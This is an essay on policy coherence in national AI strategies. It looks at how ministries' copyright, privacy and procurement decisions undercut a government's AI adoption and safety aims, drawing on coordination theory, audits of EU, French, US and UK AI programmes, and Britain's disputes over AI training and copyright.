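# Why national AI safety and adoption goals are undercut by other ministries' policies, and which coordination mechanisms help

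## What policy coherence means and how to tell when one ministry undercuts another

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence and how it plans to get it. Canada, Japan, China, the United Arab Emirates and Finland published the first ones in 2017. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) puts the number of countries with a strategy at more than 60 by 2025. The early strategies were mostly about research and industrial strength. Between 2018 and 2020 governments added ethics, workforce training and AI in public services, and since 2021 they have written more about managing risk. Many governments therefore now have two aims. The adoption aim is for AI to be built or used widely in the economy and public services. The safety aim is to prevent serious harm from AI systems through testing, rules or limits on use.

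One ministry, often the one for technology, science or industry, usually writes the strategy and takes formal responsibility for AI policy. It may control a research budget and a testing body, but it controls rather little of what determines whether it achieves its aims. A culture or justice ministry typically oversees copyright law, which governs what a company may copy to train a model. The defence ministry buys AI under its own contracts. Health officials decide who may use patient records, and trade officials decide which chips may be exported. The cabinet may have approved the strategy, but that does not change the laws these officials administer.

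A conflict between ministries exists when one ministry's rule, decision or spending makes another's stated aim harder to reach. Nobody has to intend it.

### Coherence, coordination and integration

Policy coherence is the degree to which a government's policies support each other's aims rather than obstruct them. International organisations such as the OECD took up the idea before academics did, and Lenschow, Bocquillon and Carafa, in *Understanding coherence between policy spheres*, still describe it as a "policy mantra" that scholars have neglected. They call coherence minimal when policies merely do not contradict one another, and high when they reinforce one another. Nilsson, Zamparutti and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Policy Coherence*, add that coherent policies reduce conflicts and create synergies in pursuit of objectives that the parties have jointly agreed. A target that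 the treasury and the defence ministry never accepted is a poor standard for judging either of them, so any assessment has to start from aims that the government as a whole has stated.

*Policy Coherence and Policy Domains* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2006) compares 18 areas of American policy and finds large differences in coherence. Coherence was greater where one congressional committee dominated the area or where lead federal agencies were more involved. This is some evidence for having a lead ministry, but the comparison covers only one country, and areas with a strong lead agency may have been simpler to begin with.

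*Addressing fragmented government action* (Cejudo and Michel 2015; journal version 2017) distinguishes coordination from coherence, which people often treat as the same thing. Coordination is a process in which officials share information and work under clear rules about who does what, while coherence is a property of the policies themselves. In the paper's example, the managers of two anti-poverty programmes agree that one will work in towns and the other in the countryside, to avoid duplication. If the design of both programmes restricts them to indigenous people with farmland, both will keep working in the countryside, however well the managers coordinate, until someone changes the design. Coherence also depends on coordination, since even perfectly matched programmes can stop working together once separate ministries run them.

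Integration goes further than coherence because ministries pursue a new overall goal and make their decisions, including budget decisions, to serve it. Cejudo and Michel use the example of Mexico's National Crusade against Hunger, which directed 70 programmes (later 90) from 19 ministries and agencies at 400 poor municipalities. Its committees provided coordination. The programmes would be coherent if one supplied roofs, another walls and another floors. They would be integrated if the walls programme, after finishing in a region, gave part of its budget for the next year to the roofs programme, which had not finished. Cejudo and Michel mostly describe what integration would look like rather than show it happening, and they give no figures on hunger.

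An interministerial AI committee that meets every month is evidence that ministries coordinate, but not that copyright law and the AI strategy work toward the same goals. Cejudo and Michel also insist that integration does not mean bending one policy to fit another. A head of government who orders the culture ministry to give way to the technology ministry may be right to do so, but has not integrated their policies in that sense.

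### Aims, instruments and implementation

Nilsson and colleagues look for conflict in policies' objectives, in the instruments that serve them, and in how officials implement them. In their examples from European renewable energy and regional funding, the objectives were often compatible, and conflicts arose in the instruments and above all in implementation. These are illustrations rather than a survey, but they suggest that comparing two strategy documents is not enough to rule out conflict.

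China's government wants a strong generative AI industry, but it also wants generated text to stay within political limits. These aims conflict because a chatbot that answers freely helps the industry but breaks those limits. Officials have to decide how far to pursue each aim, since better-drafted policies cannot remove the conflict.

In Britain, policy instruments conflict even though the goals behind them are compatible. A government can want AI companies to train models in the country and also want writers and musicians to earn a living. But the text and data mining exception that Parliament passed in 2014, which lets people copy copyrighted works for computer analysis without permission, covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model can't rely on it. Another instrument, such as a cheap collective licence, might serve both goals.

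Policies can conflict in implementation, as they did in Italy. In November 2021 the government adopted a programme to spread AI through companies and public administration. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people there, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The authority was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that applies in every EU country, but no other national authority in the EU used it to the same effect. The conflict therefore came from how one body applied a rule that the whole government accepted.

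Whether ministries disagree about aims or instruments probably affects how the dispute ends. Lenschow and colleagues describe Jakob Skovgaard's comparison of two disputes between the energy and climate departments of the European Commission. When the departments disagreed about values, meaning how central emission cuts should be, the energy department got its way through the hierarchy. When they disagreed about cause and effect, they reached a joint solution through discussion. The study covers only two cases, and Lenschow and colleagues call it exploratory. If the pattern holds, ministries have a better chance of a real settlement when they disagree about instruments than when they disagree about aims, where one side will tend to lose.

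### Why ministries acting in good faith still collide

The law gives each ministry a task, and that task largely determines whom its officials meet. Culture officials hear from publishers and musicians, while industry officials hear from companies that want to build data centres. A culture minister who allowed free copying because the AI strategy called for it would be neglecting the job that parliament created. *Agencies as Adversaries* (Farber, 2023) gives an American example, in which the FBI and the Defense Department fought over hacking the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Both positions were defensible readings of the agencies' mandates, since investigators have reason to want phones opened and a military that relies on secure devices has reason to want them kept secure.

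Agencies' protection of their autonomy adds to this. The classic account is *Bureaucracy* (1989) by the American political scientist James Q. Wilson. As The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarises it, front-line staff, managers and executives have different roles and incentives, and executives guard their organisation's turf. Turf here means autonomy rather than size, and the policy consultant who blogs as davekasten lists some of Wilson's cases in which agencies did not try to grow. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less Pentagon oversight. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two thirds of its budget. A reviewer for Law & Liberty also sees the general impulse as toward autonomy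 more than growth.

Ministries can undercut each other without acting in bad faith. John DiIulio, Wilson's student and co-author, recalled in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) that Wilson thought theories of rational self-interest could explain why career criminals break laws but not why most career public servants try to execute them faithfully. However, *Political drivers of policy coherence for sustainable development* (2022) lists vested interests and ideology alongside procedure as causes of incoherence, and there is no reason to think AI policy is exempt.

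The procedure also produces conflict, or at least preserves it. Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf studied the German federal ministries in the 1970s and found a pattern that Scharpf calls negative coordination, in which each ministry checks a proposal only for harm to its own interests and blocks what it dislikes. This happened because the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries still disagreed, so a ministry with an idea had to design it in advance to avoid objections.

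Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, put a number on the effect. Suppose one ministry likes a proposal, every other ministry has unrelated interests, and each is as likely to gain from the proposal as to lose. With one other ministry the chance of agreement is 1/2. With two others it is 1/4, because both have to be on the lucky side, and in general it is

(1/2)^(n−1)

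for n ministries. Five ministries give 1 in 16, about 6 per cent. Ten give 1 in 512. Real ministries are not coins, of course: they belong to one government, and some of them want the same things. What survives the unrealistic assumptions is the direction, namely that each additional body with a veto shrinks the space for new policy.

Scharpf and Mohr also note that negative coordination prevents losses only while circumstances stay the same. If outside events make the existing rules worse, a pure veto system keeps those rules for as long as one party is better off without a change. A government whose copyright, procurement and privacy rules predate generative AI is in roughly that position.

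The alternative is positive coordination, in which ministries look jointly for the best overall solution and divide the gains. This is hard because finding a good solution requires openness, while bargaining over the gains rewards secrecy. In their computer simulations, the arrangement that did well with moderate effort was a small group that coordinated positively and then had to win over everyone outside it, by avoiding harm to them or compensating them. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, also argues that negotiations work better inside an existing hierarchy or network than on their own. Wilson's cases suggest that compensation is less likely to win over a ministry that cares more about its independence than its budget.

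### A scale for how badly two aims clash

Conflicts between ministries' policies range from mild inconvenience to making a goal impossible. *Map the interactions between Sustainable Development Goals* (Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck, 2016) proposed a seven-point scale for rating how the United Nations' 17 development goals affect one another, and the scale is fairly easy to apply to ministries.

| Score | Name | Effect on the other aim | Their example |
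|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Inseparable from achieving it | Ending discrimination against women, and women's equal chance to lead |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Helps achieve it | Electricity supply helps irrigation |
| +1 | Enabling | Creates conditions that further it | Electric light lets children do homework at night |
| 0 | Consistent | No significant effect | Education and ocean conservation |
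| −1 | Constraining | Limits the options | Climate policy narrows energy choices |
| −2 | Counteracting | Clashes with it | Consumption for growth against waste reduction |
| −3 | Cancelling | Makes it impossible | Full protection of nature reserves excludes public access |

For each score, they ask whether the effect is reversible, whether it runs in both directions, how strong it is, and how certain it is. They also warn that scores depend on place. In the Nordic countries, for example, bioenergy markets have strengthened farming and forestry, although people widely assume that growing crops for energy competes with food.

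The −3 score at the bottom of the table may overstate some conflicts. The nature reserve example scores −3 because of the word "full", but a reserve with marked paths protects most of the wildlife and lets people in. Many conflicts between ministries may likewise score −3 only while each side states its aim in absolute terms.

In an invented example of how the scale can mislead, a government has promised that AI will read scans in every public hospital within three years. The science ministry is paying for the software (+2), the health ministry is buying the equipment (+2), the finance ministry lets hospitals carry money over from one year to the next (+1), and the education ministry is training radiographers (+1). But the justice ministry administers a privacy law that forbids scans to leave the hospital that took them, and the only suitable software runs elsewhere, so the law scores −3.

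The average is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 3) / 5 = +0.6, which looks like mild support across government, but the hospitals get nothing. If all four supportive ministries moved to +3, the average would rise to +1.8 and the hospitals would still get nothing. If instead those four kept their original scores and the justice ministry moved from −3 to −1 by allowing scans to travel under supervision, the average would be only +1.0, but the project could go ahead. Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck do not propose averaging, which would be hard to justify because the scores are ranks and the step from −2 to −3 is a step from difficulty to impossibility. A better measure is the lowest score held by a ministry with the legal power to act on it.

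### The test for each case

Judging a case requires five facts: the government's stated aim, the agency that acted against it, the legal power the agency used, the effect on the aim, and the coordination mechanism the government tried. A coordination mechanism is any standing arrangement meant to align ministries, such as a lead ministry, committee, shared rule or statutory duty. The legal power matters because some ministries can block an aim while others can only complain about it. The effect must be an actual event, such as a withdrawn product or a cancelled contract, because each side in these disputes predicts disaster if the other prevails.

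A conflict counts as reduced when three conditions hold. The agencies follow one rule, so a company does not get different answers from different offices. The rule survives the next awkward decision or a change of minister. The government has not dropped either aim.

The last condition matters most. Without it, a government could meet Lenschow and colleagues' minimal standard more easily by giving up its safety aim, because its other policies would no longer conflict with that aim. Narrowing the aim can have the same effect less visibly. Lenschow and colleagues describe research by Kristina Kurze and Andrea Lenschow on the European Union, which once connected energy policy to air, water, biodiversity and health, but later only to climate change. Carbon capture and storage then looked like a model of coherent policy, though it looked less good against the earlier, broader aim. In AI policy,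 a government can likewise narrow "safety" to mean security against attack while keeping its documents consistent.

By this test, Italy's data protection authority undercut the government's aim of wider AI use when it used its powers under European privacy law and left the country without ChatGPT for about four weeks. No mechanism linked the authority to the ministries behind the AI programme, and ministers could not have overruled it because the law makes it independent. The service came back after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls. Those changes did not reduce the conflict between wider AI use and privacy protection or give the government a rule for the next case, and in January 2025 the same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

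### When incoherence is useful

There is a respectable argument that some incoherence is good for a government. Its best-known source is the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in the 1960s that no central planner knows enough to weigh every interest. Officials who each defend one interest bring local knowledge, notice harms that others missed, and correct mistakes in small steps. On this view, the Italian authority did its job by forcing a company to explain what it did with people's data. Faveri and Bhasin's *Regional and National AI Strategies* mentions that incoherent policy can also benefit consumers by increasing competition between firms or between governments.

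Scharpf and Mohr partly accept Lindblom's view of mutual adjustment. It can work, they argue, but if each party only reacts to the others' moves, the result can be an endless round of countermoves or a settlement that leaves everyone worse off. Vetoes prevent that but also block most improvements. With or without vetoes, the benefits reach only the interests that somebody represents. This matters for AI because publishers and AI companies have lobbyists, while most of the people whom a future accident would harm do not know that they would be affected. Lindblom later conceded that business has more influence than his early theory allowed.

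The test therefore does not treat conflict as a fault in itself. An agency that objects may be right, so the record of a case should include what the agency was protecting and whether its objection improved the lead ministry's plan. But an objection that catches an error is no longer useful once the error is corrected. If two offices are still giving a company opposite instructions two years later, the delay is harmful, and Lindblom's argument does not justify it.

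## What audits and comparative studies say about national AI strategies since 2017

Most of the systematic evidence on national AI strategies comes from researchers who read the documents and auditors who check whether governments spent the money and completed the tasks. It mostly concerns promises that governments kept late or not at all, and very little of it concerns ministries working against each other.

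A government can fail to deliver because nobody wrote the guidance or the money came two years late. A conflict between ministries usually arises because some office did its job, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT. More staff and money will often help a government that has not delivered, but a better-staffed privacy authority may block more products. The two problems can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a ministry's veto may be the reason a deadline was missed.

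### Studies of the documents

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 countries with a published strategy by the end of 2025 and coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 strategies written in English. These strategies largely make the same promises, with 71 supporting national research and 68 committing to the ethical use of AI. Far fewer contain anything that might restrain a company or an agency. Human rights are a named goal in 23, and fewer than 30 rely on legislation or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical language with little substance.

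The research compared countries with one another and with their regional organisations, so it can't detect conflict between ministries of the same government. Two countries could publish identical strategies even if the ministries within each were badly divided. The regional comparison does show that governments can endorse the same wording and still differ. The Nordic and Baltic governments agree on broad ethical values, but many of their national goals and methods have no counterpart in the regional strategy. Ministries that sign the same strategy could differ in the same way.

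Azin and Zandhessami listed 12 objectives, eight methods for anticipating the future and ten policy instruments, and scored the links between them in each strategy from 0 to 3. A pair scored 1 if both items only appeared in the document, 2 if the text implied a connection, and 3 if it explained how one would serve the other. Finland, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany were the most coherent, and all four had a body meant to coordinate AI policy across departments. Across the whole sample, countries' coordination scores correlated with their alignment scores (r = 0.67).

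This is the most direct statistical evidence that coordination mechanisms and coherent AI strategies go together, but it is fairly weak. The paper gives the sample as 15 to 20 strategies, though its table lists 20 countries. With 20 countries, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.86. Creating institutions and setting up coordination mechanisms are also two of the ten instruments, so founding a coordinating body may in itself raise a government's alignment score. The bodies are also very different. Canada's, for example, is CIFAR, a research institute with no authority over ministries.

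The larger problem is that the scoring rewards good drafting. A strategy earns a 3 when its writers explain a link, whether or not anybody acts on it, and Azin and Zandhessami accept that official documents may not capture what happens in practice. Their clearest finding is a gap between the adoption and safety aims. Some 85 per cent of the strategies explicitly link economic competitiveness to research funding. Ethical or responsible AI is also an objective in 85 per cent, but often with a vague policy instrument or none. So even on paper, governments have tended to provide better instruments for adoption than for safety.

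Adoption plans also have gaps in how they cover governments' own use of AI. In *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government*, Van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi (2025) coded 816 passages on public administration in 26 strategies from 25 European countries. They found many plans for improving data and working with companies, but few for building the administration's own skills or paying for the change. If a strategy has no budget, adoption depends on whichever ministry funds the hospital or the tax office. The study covers only plans, so it cannot show late delivery or conflict between ministries.

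Researchers study strategy texts partly because governments have published little else. According to Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, most strategies have no roadmap for carrying them out and no way of tracking progress. Within the EU, only Finland, France and Hungary had set performance indicators. Canada published its first progress report in 2023, six years after its strategy. Pelissari and colleagues, who were helping to revise Brazil's strategy, started from a government-linked list of 56 indicators and arrived at 30 that officials could feasibly collect. The original list was grouped under headings such as adoption, research output and skills, none of which concerns whether ministries act consistently.

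### The European and French audits

Auditors can examine spending and internal records as well as strategy documents. In *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors assessed how the European Commission had carried out the EU's AI plans of 2018 and 2021. It also surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, and 20 replied.

The auditors found weak coordination. The only coordinating body for the plans was an expert group of national officials, which had no comprehensive high-level mandate and no terms of reference. Between 2018 and 2022 it hardly discussed research priorities, although research took the largest share of public support. A separate expert group worked on the digital research strategy, and the two groups did not coordinate. Ten member states published strategies by the plan's June 2019 deadline, and four still had none in mid-2023.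 Only nine of the 20 authorities that replied had set multi-year spending targets. The Commission noticed that its seven priority sectors only partly matched the national ones but did not follow this up, and it stopped monitoring national strategies in 2023.

The Commission nearly met its 2018–2020 target of €1.5 billion in AI research grants, reaching €1.4 billion. In 2021–2022 it fell €0.6 billion short, mainly because the EU did not adopt its new research programme, Horizon Europe, until April 2021. Several Commission departments and agencies funded AI research without a common body to plan it, and the EU paid for three separate classifications of AI. This lack of coordination was wasteful, but it didn't stop anyone from reaching their goals.

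The auditors came closer to finding a real policy conflict when they looked at private investment. The plans aimed to increase companies' contributions to research, but the Commission's new partnership with industry on AI, data and robotics set companies a target of €1.3 billion, about a third of the combined €4.1 billion target for the two earlier partnerships. The EU's planned share of the total rose from 25 to 50 per cent. The auditors said these targets contradicted the plans' aim. They also found that the EU's ethics guidelines for AI did not bind the Commission when it managed EU funds. In both cases the Commission set both the aim and the rules that worked against it, so these are contradictions within one institution rather than disputes between ministries.

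The audit offers little evidence on whether the safety and adoption goals conflict, partly because the auditors did not examine the text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. They did note that the Commission's impact assessment had not shown how the proposed rules would affect the EU's attractiveness to investors. An assessment that did so could have given both sides an estimate of this effect before they started arguing about it.

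The European Court of Auditors contrasted the EU's arrangements with those in the United States, where the National Science and Technology Council set up a permanent committee in 2018 to coordinate federal agencies' AI research. The auditors took this benchmark largely from American plans and did not test whether the committee had changed any agency's decisions.

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, draws on a review of about 20 public bodies and interviews with about 50 people. The state spent roughly €1.3 billion on the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, though the Cour gives this figure cautiously because budget tracking was so patchy. For 2023–2025 the state planned €1.1 billion, a third less than it had announced, and by 30 June 2025 it had used 35 per cent of the credits. France is one of the few countries with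 performance indicators, but these evidently do not guarantee that a government can track its spending.

The results were uneven. French AI research gained ground, and the number of AI start-ups doubled between 2021 and 2025 to more than 1,000. But the Cour des comptes concluded that the second phase, which was meant to spread AI through the economy, had not brought the expected acceleration. Support for companies that wanted to use AI was very modest, and public administration had fallen behind. The auditors attributed the changes of plan to tight public finances and the need to move money toward generative AI, which the government had not foreseen before ChatGPT. The government was cutting one part of its adoption goal to fund another, and this did not require one ministry to obstruct another.

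The Cour calls the strategy's governance complex but also reports several cases of successful coordination with other parts of France 2030, the state's investment programme. Continuity was also a problem. In July 2026 the French MP Antoine Valentin said in a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant from July 2025 to March 2026 and that nobody had steered the strategy during that time. He attributed this to the Cour, but its report appeared four months before the new coordinator arrived, so only his word supports the full eight months. If he is right, one resignation was enough to stop this coordination mechanism from working.

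Meanwhile, French officials had started using AI without waiting for the strategy. Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026), inspectors reporting to the government on AI in public administration, estimated that unregulated use might involve up to 40 per cent of public employees. They saw this as both a sign of appetite for AI and a source of risk. An audit of credits would not detect this use. An official who pastes a case file into a public chatbot advances the adoption aim but damages the safety aim, without any ministry having made a decision.

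### Counting completed tasks in the United States and Britain

The best-known attempt to count completed tasks is American and now mainly of historical interest. In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They divided the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders, on American leadership in AI and on trustworthy AI in government, into 45 legal requirements and searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one.

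Lawrence, Cui and Ho could verify compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements, or 17 at most. Nearly half of the agencies required to publish an inventory of their AI uses had not done so, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Of the agencies required to publish a plan setting out their legal authority to regulate AI, 88 per cent had not. The researchers blamed weak capacity, especially a lack of senior leadership and resources. Because they relied on public evidence, they may have missed work that agencies completed but never published. They measured compliance and did not look for agencies obstructing one another. But the missing regulatory plans also mattered for conflict between agencies, because the plans would have shown in advance which agencies had legal powers over AI.

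In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 23 agencies, of which 20 had declared about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Fifteen of those 20 inventories contained gaps or errors. The White House budget office had also not issued the guidance on buying and using AI that a 2020 law required, and GAO warned that agencies would probably develop inconsistent policies without it. Late central guidance can therefore lead to conflicting rules, because agencies write their own in the meantime.

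By September 2024 the record looked much better. GAO found that agencies had met all 13 management and staffing requirements that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set for completion by March 2024. Full compliance did not mean the policy would last, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That year GAO listed 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight or advisory groups. These counts indicate how much there is to coordinate but don't measure how well it is done.

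In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically in one or two ways, and 21 per cent had a strategy for it. The Cabinet Office and the technology department shared responsibility for government use of AI at the time. The survey measured uptake and preparation but did not count decisions by one department that set back another.

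### Why a strategy can look coherent while agencies act against it

Part of the explanation is scope. Faveri and Bhasin counted a document as a national AI strategy only if it was strictly about AI and covered the whole country. That rule is sensible, but it excludes the AI strategy of Canada's defence department and plans for single sectors such as health. Only 15 of the 74 strategies name national security as a goal, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may deal with it in separate security documents. If so, someone who reads only the AI strategy would see no contradiction with military policy, because the strategy doesn't cover the military.

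Strategies also often omit existing law, although it still binds officials. Britain is among the four most coherent countries in Azin and Zandhessami's ranking, yet its 2014 copyright exception never covered commercial AI training. The exception was neither an objective nor an instrument of the strategy, so the two coders did not score it.

The drafting process probably makes this worse. Ministries usually comment on a strategy before the cabinet approves it, and under Scharpf's negative coordination, the easiest way to settle an objection is to soften the wording. The phrase "ethical AI" stays in because no ministry has reason to object to it, but a sentence saying which ministry gives way when a safety test delays a product would start an argument. Some of the harmony that researchers measure may therefore come from leaving the disputes out. That would be hard to prove without the successive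 drafts, but it fits the pattern of 68 commitments to ethical use and fewer than 30 to legislation or regulation.

### Why case studies are needed

None of this evidence shows how often ministries undercut AI aims. Auditors usually examine only what falls within the mandate of the body in charge of the strategy. The European auditors examined the Commission, and the French auditors examined the AI strategy's programmes and governance. To detect a conflict, they would also have had to ask the offices that run copyright, procurement or trade what they had decided and how those decisions had hindered the AI programme. None of these studies tested whether countries with coherent documents deliver more, so a high alignment score is not evidence of better results.

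A case study can trace a decision from the law that allowed it to the product or contract it stopped, and can show whether a committee or a shared rule made any difference. It can also distinguish a veto from a missed deadline, if the officials involved left a record. But the sample is biased, because disputes become public when someone loses badly or goes to the press, while a ministry that drops a harmful rule after a phone call leaves no trace. Case studies therefore probably exaggerate how often coordination fails, and they are weak evidence of how common conflict is.

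## Britain: copyright law and the plan to train AI models

British governments have twice tried to change copyright law so that companies could train AI models in the country without seeking permission for every work. Both times they dropped the plan after the creative industries protested. The first attempt lasted seven months, from June 2022. The second began in December 2024 and ended fifteen months later with no preferred policy. In autumn 2026 a minister cited the unreformed law as a reason not to pass a law on AI safety.

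Copyright affects AI training because training involves copying. A developer downloads text, images or other works, often billions of them, converts them into a form that a neural network can process, and uses them to adjust the network's numerical weights. Downloading and converting both make copies. In Britain, a company that copies protected works to train a commercial model usually needs the owners' permission, because the 2014 exception for text and data mining does not cover commercial training. The finished model raises a separate legal question, since it may contain no copy of any particular work. The law of the country where the copying happens applies. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), large AI companies told the government that they train abroad, usually in the United States. Developers there argue that the American doctrine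 of "fair use" permits the copying, and they can then offer the model in Britain.

### The 2022 plan and the failed code

The first plan came from the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), which handles copyright policy and then answered to the business department. It would have let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, for any purpose, with no opt-out for owners. On 1 February 2023 George Freeman, the minister for intellectual property, told the House of Commons that the plan would not go ahead because the creative industries strongly opposed it. He added that it had come out after he left the government, in a period of turmoil. But Managing IP's *UK IP minister moves on but questions remain over AI comments* noted that the IPO published the plan on 28 June 2022, nine days before Freeman resigned on 7 July. With the responsible minister distancing himself from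 it, the plan had little chance against an organised industry.

Six days after that announcement the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over both AI and copyright policy. The IPO then brought AI companies and rights holders together to write a voluntary code of practice, and in February 2024 the government announced that they had failed to agree on one. Neither side had much reason to compromise, because the law already favoured rights holders and the largest developers could train abroad. Scharpf and Mohr's point about vetoes applies here, because a voluntary code needs everyone's consent and each side could accept having no code.

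### The 2024 consultation

A new Labour government tried again on 17 December 2024, when the technology department, the IPO and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport published a joint consultation. It had three objectives: to let rights holders control the use of their work and charge for it, to give developers easy and lawful access to large amounts of online material, and to increase openness about what goes into a model. The government offered four options and preferred the exception with an opt-out. The table's last column draws on the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that followed in March 2026.

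| Option | Support | Expected effect on AI in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 10% | Training of the most advanced models stays abroad |
| 1. Require licences in all cases, including for models trained abroad | 81% | Training stays abroad, and some foreign models may arrive late or not at all |
| 2. Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% of online responses | Best for developers, though energy costs and other barriers remain |
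| 3. Exception with an opt-out and transparency rules | 3% | Between options 0 and 2, depending on how many owners opt out |

About 350 of the 11,520 responses supported the government's preferred option. The totals are a better measure of who was organised than of what the public thinks. Most replies came from creators and their representatives, and DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that over 3,000 used template letters or answers. Technology companies mostly favoured one of the two exceptions. An earlier count of only the online replies found 88 per cent support for option 1. The government promised that people would read every reply without help from AI, which took about 80 officials.

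Both departments signed the consultation, so their differences show mainly in their duties and in what their ministers said later. The technology department wanted developers to have data because it feared that companies would otherwise build their models in countries with looser rules. It also saw an advantage in matching the EU, which already has a copyright exception with an opt-out. The culture department looks after the industries that would supply the data, and it wanted owners to keep control and be paid. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, later spoke of "existential" challenges for parts of those industries. Liz Kendall, who became technology secretary in 2025, also defended creators' claims to control and payment, but she warned that if disclosure duties were heavy, large AI companies would carry on in the United States.

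However, the culture department had no legal power to block anything. Copyright policy belonged to the technology department through the IPO, and Chris Bryant was a minister in both departments. The obstacle was an Act of Parliament that only Parliament could amend, and the creative industries had strong allies there, especially in the House of Lords. Putting AI and copyright under one ministry therefore moved the conflict from the cabinet to Parliament but did not end it.

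### How the opt-out would have worked

Under present law, a developer has to ask permission before copying a work. The preferred option would instead have let a developer with lawful access to a work copy it for data mining, including AI training, unless the owner had reserved the right in a form that software can read. Website owners usually do this with robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to leave alone. Hidden labels in an image file or a central register of works could serve the same purpose. The exception would have covered only copying, so a company whose model reproduced a song lyric for its users could still have infringed copyright.

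Rights holders wanted a reservation to follow the work, so that a novelist who opted out once would be opted out everywhere. Developers wanted it to apply only to the place where the crawler found the material, and to count only if it was in place when the material was collected. OpenAI warned that otherwise every new training run would need a fresh legal review. Under the developers' approach, a publisher could protect its own site but not a copy that someone had posted on another. The rights holders' approach would require developers to recognise a work wherever it appeared among billions of pages.

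The policy's effect depended on how many copyright owners would opt out, which nobody knew. If most did, developers in Britain would have little more training material than they have now. If few did because opting out was too difficult, the policy would come close to the broad exception, and owners trying to sell licences would be "competing with free". Many AI companies predicted the first result and most creators predicted the second, so the compromise had opponents on both sides.

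### The Lords and the deadline

Before the government had made up its mind, Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, attached copyright protections to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which did not otherwise change copyright law. One version said ministers must make rules on what developers have to disclose about their training data. The Commons rejected it because it might cost public money, and MPs who reject an amendment on that ground need not give any other reason. Kidron then took out the enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may". The Lords passed the new wording on 19 May 2025, and the Commons rejected it three days later on the same ground, according to the publishers' trade body PPA (2025).

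Kidron's next amendment would have required a ministerial statement on the scale of copyright infringement within three months of the government's report, and a draft Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). The Lords passed it by 242 votes to 116, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. Parallel Parliament also records that, in the same debate, the minister passed on the technology secretary's regret that the preferred option had seemed to take a side. The Commons refused this amendment too. On 11 June the Lords gave way, after defeating the government five times by the count in PYMNTS's *UK Data Bill (Finally) Passes* (2025). In return they had won a shorter deadline for the government's answer, nine months instead of twelve.

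The result was three short sections of the Act. Section 135 required an assessment of the economic impact of each of the four options on copyright owners and on AI developers and users. Section 136 required a report on the four options, with proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, including for AI systems developed abroad. Section 137 required an interim progress statement. The Act passed in June 2025, so the assessment and report were due by 18 March 2026.

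These sections worked as a coordination mechanism, although they never mention the culture department. They gave the duty to the technology secretary, who could hardly have described the effects on musicians and publishers without the culture department, which deals with them. The two secretaries of state held joint meetings with both industries in July and September 2025. Four technical working groups with more than 50 members met in November and December, and in January 2026 both ministers appeared together before a Lords committee. Under negative coordination a ministry can let a proposal die by doing nothing, which in this case would have been unlawful.

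The sections required a response, but two departments that disagree can comply most easily by publishing a document that promises more work. A duty to publish a draft Bill, which the Commons had rejected, would have been harder to meet without settling the disagreement, because a Bill has to specify who may copy what. After publication, a peer asked whether an impact assessment with no preferred option met the requirement of section 135. The government replied that the section required an assessment of each option and that it had provided one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording of the Act seems to support that reply.

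### Two objections to the opt-out

The deadline did lead ministers to learn some lessons. At the January session, Nandy told the Communications and Digital Committee that it had been a "mistake" to start with a preferred model, and that the government had not fully understood the difficulties of an opt-out before it consulted (*AI and copyright*, 2026). Kendall called the moment a "reset".

Oliver Ilott, the technology department's director general for AI, described two practical objections that officials had heard. The first was that an opt-out puts the work on the copyright owner. A large publisher can pay someone to reserve its rights, but a freelance illustrator would have to learn how to do it properly. The second was that if opting out became extremely easy, everyone might withdraw their material, and the exception would fail to give developers the access it was created to provide.

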